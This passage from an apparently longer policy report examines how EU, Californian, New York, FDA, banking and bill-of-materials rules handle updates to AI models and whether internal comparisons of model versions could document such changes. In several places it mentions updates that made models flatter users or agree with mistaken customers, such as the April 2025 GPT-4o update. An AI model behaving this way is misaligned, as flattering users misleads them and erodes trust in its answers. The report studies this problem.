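The retailer would have to train on about 1.7 million times as many tokens to reach the threshold.

If a business can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the retailer's model has no systemic risk, the retailer's threshold would drop from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. Two companies could train the same model on the same trillion tokens, and only the one that couldn't find out or estimate the original compute would exceed its threshold.

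The compute used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same procedure for their warm and cold models, so the training must have taken similar amounts of compute, but only the warm models became consistently less accurate. By the Commission's compute measure, both changes are negligible and about the same size.

The same weights can also have different compute totals. For a model with systemic risk, the total includes the compute used to generate private training examples, even those the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Another company could train an identical model on the same 10 answers after somebody has published them, and it would not have to count the compute that produced them.

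Estimates are also allowed a 30% margin of error. Suppose a company estimates its modification at 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the original at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio is 30%, just under the threshold. If the two estimates are off by 30% in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 16% or as high as 56%.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy, but values it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It also wants to spare most businesses that adapt a model from the full set of duties, and accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. The rule may work for deciding who has those duties, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether a model still behaves as it did. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update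 the Act's separate compute threshold for general-purpose models, which tens of models were about to pass, but that it had not committed to doing so by April.

The one-third test is only indicative, so other evidence could matter in a disputed case. A regulator might use a behavioural comparison, supported by findings about the model's internals, to argue that a small fine-tune had significantly changed the model's capabilities. The Commission's FAQ leaves less room for this argument because it describes the one-third figure more like a fixed rule.

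A business that does take on the duties has to document only its own modification, so its document would look like a change record. But the FAQ describes the contents as the changes made and the new training data, so the business could comply without investigating side effects.

If the retailer instead fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's API, the developer might count as the one who modified it, because the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor.

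### The Commission's access to models

Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model directly, either when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks. A Commission regulation sets out how the Commission obtains access and involves independent experts. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

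The law firm CMS noted that under the draft regulation, the Commission could require access to a model's weights and source code as well as its API. With the weights of two versions, the Commission's experts could use Diff Mining, crosscoders or any other diffing method without relying on the developer's comparison. They would need the earlier snapshot. If the Commission's broad definition of a model covers every version, the Commission could argue that access to the model includes access to its earlier versions. A developer might object if the snapshot had never been on sale, like the early snapshot in Anthropic's comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

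### High-risk systems and "substantial modification"

The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, don't apply yet. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit.

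Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe the relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life. It also requires dated and signed test reports. The Act has no equally explicit requirement for general-purpose models.

If a change is a "substantial modification", the system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not depend on compute. Suppose the retailer used its friendlier model to rank job applications. The purpose would stay the same, but if the training had made the model less accurate, the system might no longer meet the Act's accuracy requirement.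 The retailer could then need a new assessment, even though the training used 1.7 million times less compute than the one-third rule requires.

Providers can plan for some changes by describing them in the original documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the record may stay inside the company until an authority requests it. Tests of accuracy and bias would be more useful evidence than a list of latents, because they address the legal requirements directly. Comparing the model's internals before and after the change could still help the provider decide which tests to repeat.

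### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

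The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. They must also follow the framework and, if they materially change it, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can hold a large developer to its own definition, even if that definition is lenient. A smaller frontier developer must publish the same basic report for a substantially modified model, but it doesn't have to explain how it decides which modifications count.

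The basic report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement by outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If an update caused a model to flatter users or give worse medical advice, the developer could comply fully without mentioning either effect.

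Under SB 53, a system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report. The law does not require a comparison of snapshots, but Anthropic could include one in such a card, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption could protect a developer from penalties if an internal comparison turns out to be wrong. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

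An earlier California law, which the Legislature summarises in its introduction to SB 53, covers far more models. It requires developers of generative AI systems open to the public to post documentation about their training data, and to do so again for each substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the system functions or performs, and this can include the results of fine-tuning. The retailer's friendlier chatbot might well qualify, in which case its customers would get information about the training data but not about what the model had learned from it.

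### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules under the act. The final version adopts California's revenue threshold of $500 million and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

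AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists the release date, supported languages and output modalities among the contents of New York's transparency report, much as in California. Since New York brought its law closer to California's, a substantially modified model will probably require a report there too. The new office's power to make rules may matter more for change records, because it could let New York set more specific requirements without a new statute.

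Congress may override both laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act of 2026, that would restrict state legislation for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both bills were still drafts when these accounts appeared.

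The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The verifier would assess on an ongoing basis whether a developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and so might well want to compare versions of a model after an update. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

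### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let manufacturers get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

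Take a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its manufacturer expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. FDA guidance recommends a plan with three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, in this case retraining so that the program works with the new scanners.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must reach, and the way the update will get to users.
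3. An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each modification and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the retrained program meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without submitting another application. A change that the plan doesn't cover may require a new application.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer should compare the device with and without each modification, and also consider the combined effect of all the modifications. Assessing the combined effect would have been appropriate for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though the assessment would still have needed a test for sycophancy. The manufacturer also sets the success criteria in the plan before seeing the results, a safeguard that developers have yet to adopt when they compare snapshots.

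The FDA mainly wants to know whether the changed device remains safe and effective for its intended use. A manufacturer could add an internal comparison to its protocol, for example to check whether the program had started relying on a scanner's label printed in the corner of the image. This would support the clinical performance tests, which the manufacturer would still need to run. The FDA's approach suits a stroke detector better than a chatbot, because the manufacturer can define the detector's task and measure its errors. A general-purpose model has no complete list of what it should still do after an update.

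### Banks

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued general guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It covered models for tasks such as estimating loan losses. The supervisors expected banks to revalidate models after material changes, with some independence from the people who built or used them. They also expected banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and its limits.

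On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that document. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other agencies and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes the approach as risk-based in *Model Risk Management* (2026). *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, reports that the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models.

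If that is right, banks can still use the guidance when they retrain a conventional credit-scoring model, but not when they fine-tune a language model. Other laws still apply in both cases. For example, US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision.

In 2025, Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater proposed that financial firms use interpretability to detect bias and invented facts in language models, and to help meet regulatory duties of this kind. The idea is attractive for lending, but a latent for an applicant's gender can be active without affecting the decision.

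A bank could test whether an update made its model rely more on gender by suppressing the latent that represents gender in both versions and counting how many decisions change. An increase from 2% in the old version to 9% in the new one would be evidence of greater reliance, provided that suppressing unrelated latents had much less effect. Changing the stated gender on test applications would be cheaper and easier to explain to a supervisor. Suppressing the latent would be most useful where the model infers gender from other details, such as a gap in employment, which a tester might not think to change.

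### Bills of materials

Software suppliers can record changes more simply with a software bill of materials, which lists the supplier, name and version of each component in a program. In 2021 guidance, the US Department of Commerce called for a new list with every new build or release. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most connected products to draw up such lists from December 2027. Security teams use the lists to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects software they run.

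AI bills of materials extend these lists to models and datasets. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record a model's training data and performance. CycloneDX can also record a component's ancestors and the patches made to them, including a diff. This works well for source code, and a developer could use the same part of the document to link to a model's change record.

Issuing a new list for every release avoids arguments about whether a change is substantial. The list then has to be easy to produce, so it mostly contains facts that software can collect automatically. An AI bill of materials could show the retailer that its supplier had replaced one snapshot with another and used a new dataset. The retailer would need other evidence to learn whether the new snapshot agreed more often with mistaken customers.

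### Would a regulator accept an internal comparison?

None of these laws, codes or guidelines requires a developer to compare the internals of two versions of a model. Most would let a developer submit such a comparison voluntarily, but its value varies a good deal.

| Rules | Trigger for a new or updated record | Main reader | Value of an internal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation and Code of Practice | Changes to the documented information, or to the case for accepting the model's risks | AI Office | Useful for noticing changes that tests missed |
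| EU one-third rule | A modification by another company, usually above a third of the original compute | AI Office, on request | Irrelevant to the compute test, possibly useful in a dispute |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Relevant changes, with a new assessment after a substantial modification | The provider, then authorities | Useful for choosing which tests to repeat |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Acceptable in a system card, but unnecessary |
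| FDA change control plans | Changes the manufacturer wants authorised in advance | FDA reviewers | Useful alongside performance tests |
| US bank guidance of 2011, now replaced | Material changes | The bank's validators and supervisors | Useful for validation |
| Bills of materials | Every release | Security teams | Irrelevant to the basic list |

Regulators have good reason not to require internal comparisons yet. Nobody has measured how often these methods miss unplanned changes in commercial updates, so a regulator couldn't tell developers what share of those changes a method must find. Requiring a comparison might also encourage developers to choose whichever method reports the fewest changes.

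The rules on keeping records are a more immediate obstacle. Signatories to the EU's Code must keep old documentation forms, and California requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, but neither rule specifically requires them to keep the old weights. If a developer deletes a snapshot, nobody can later repeat the comparison or try a better method on it. Storing a snapshot costs little compared with training. At two bytes per weight, a snapshot of the retailer's 70-billion-weight model would take 140 gigabytes.
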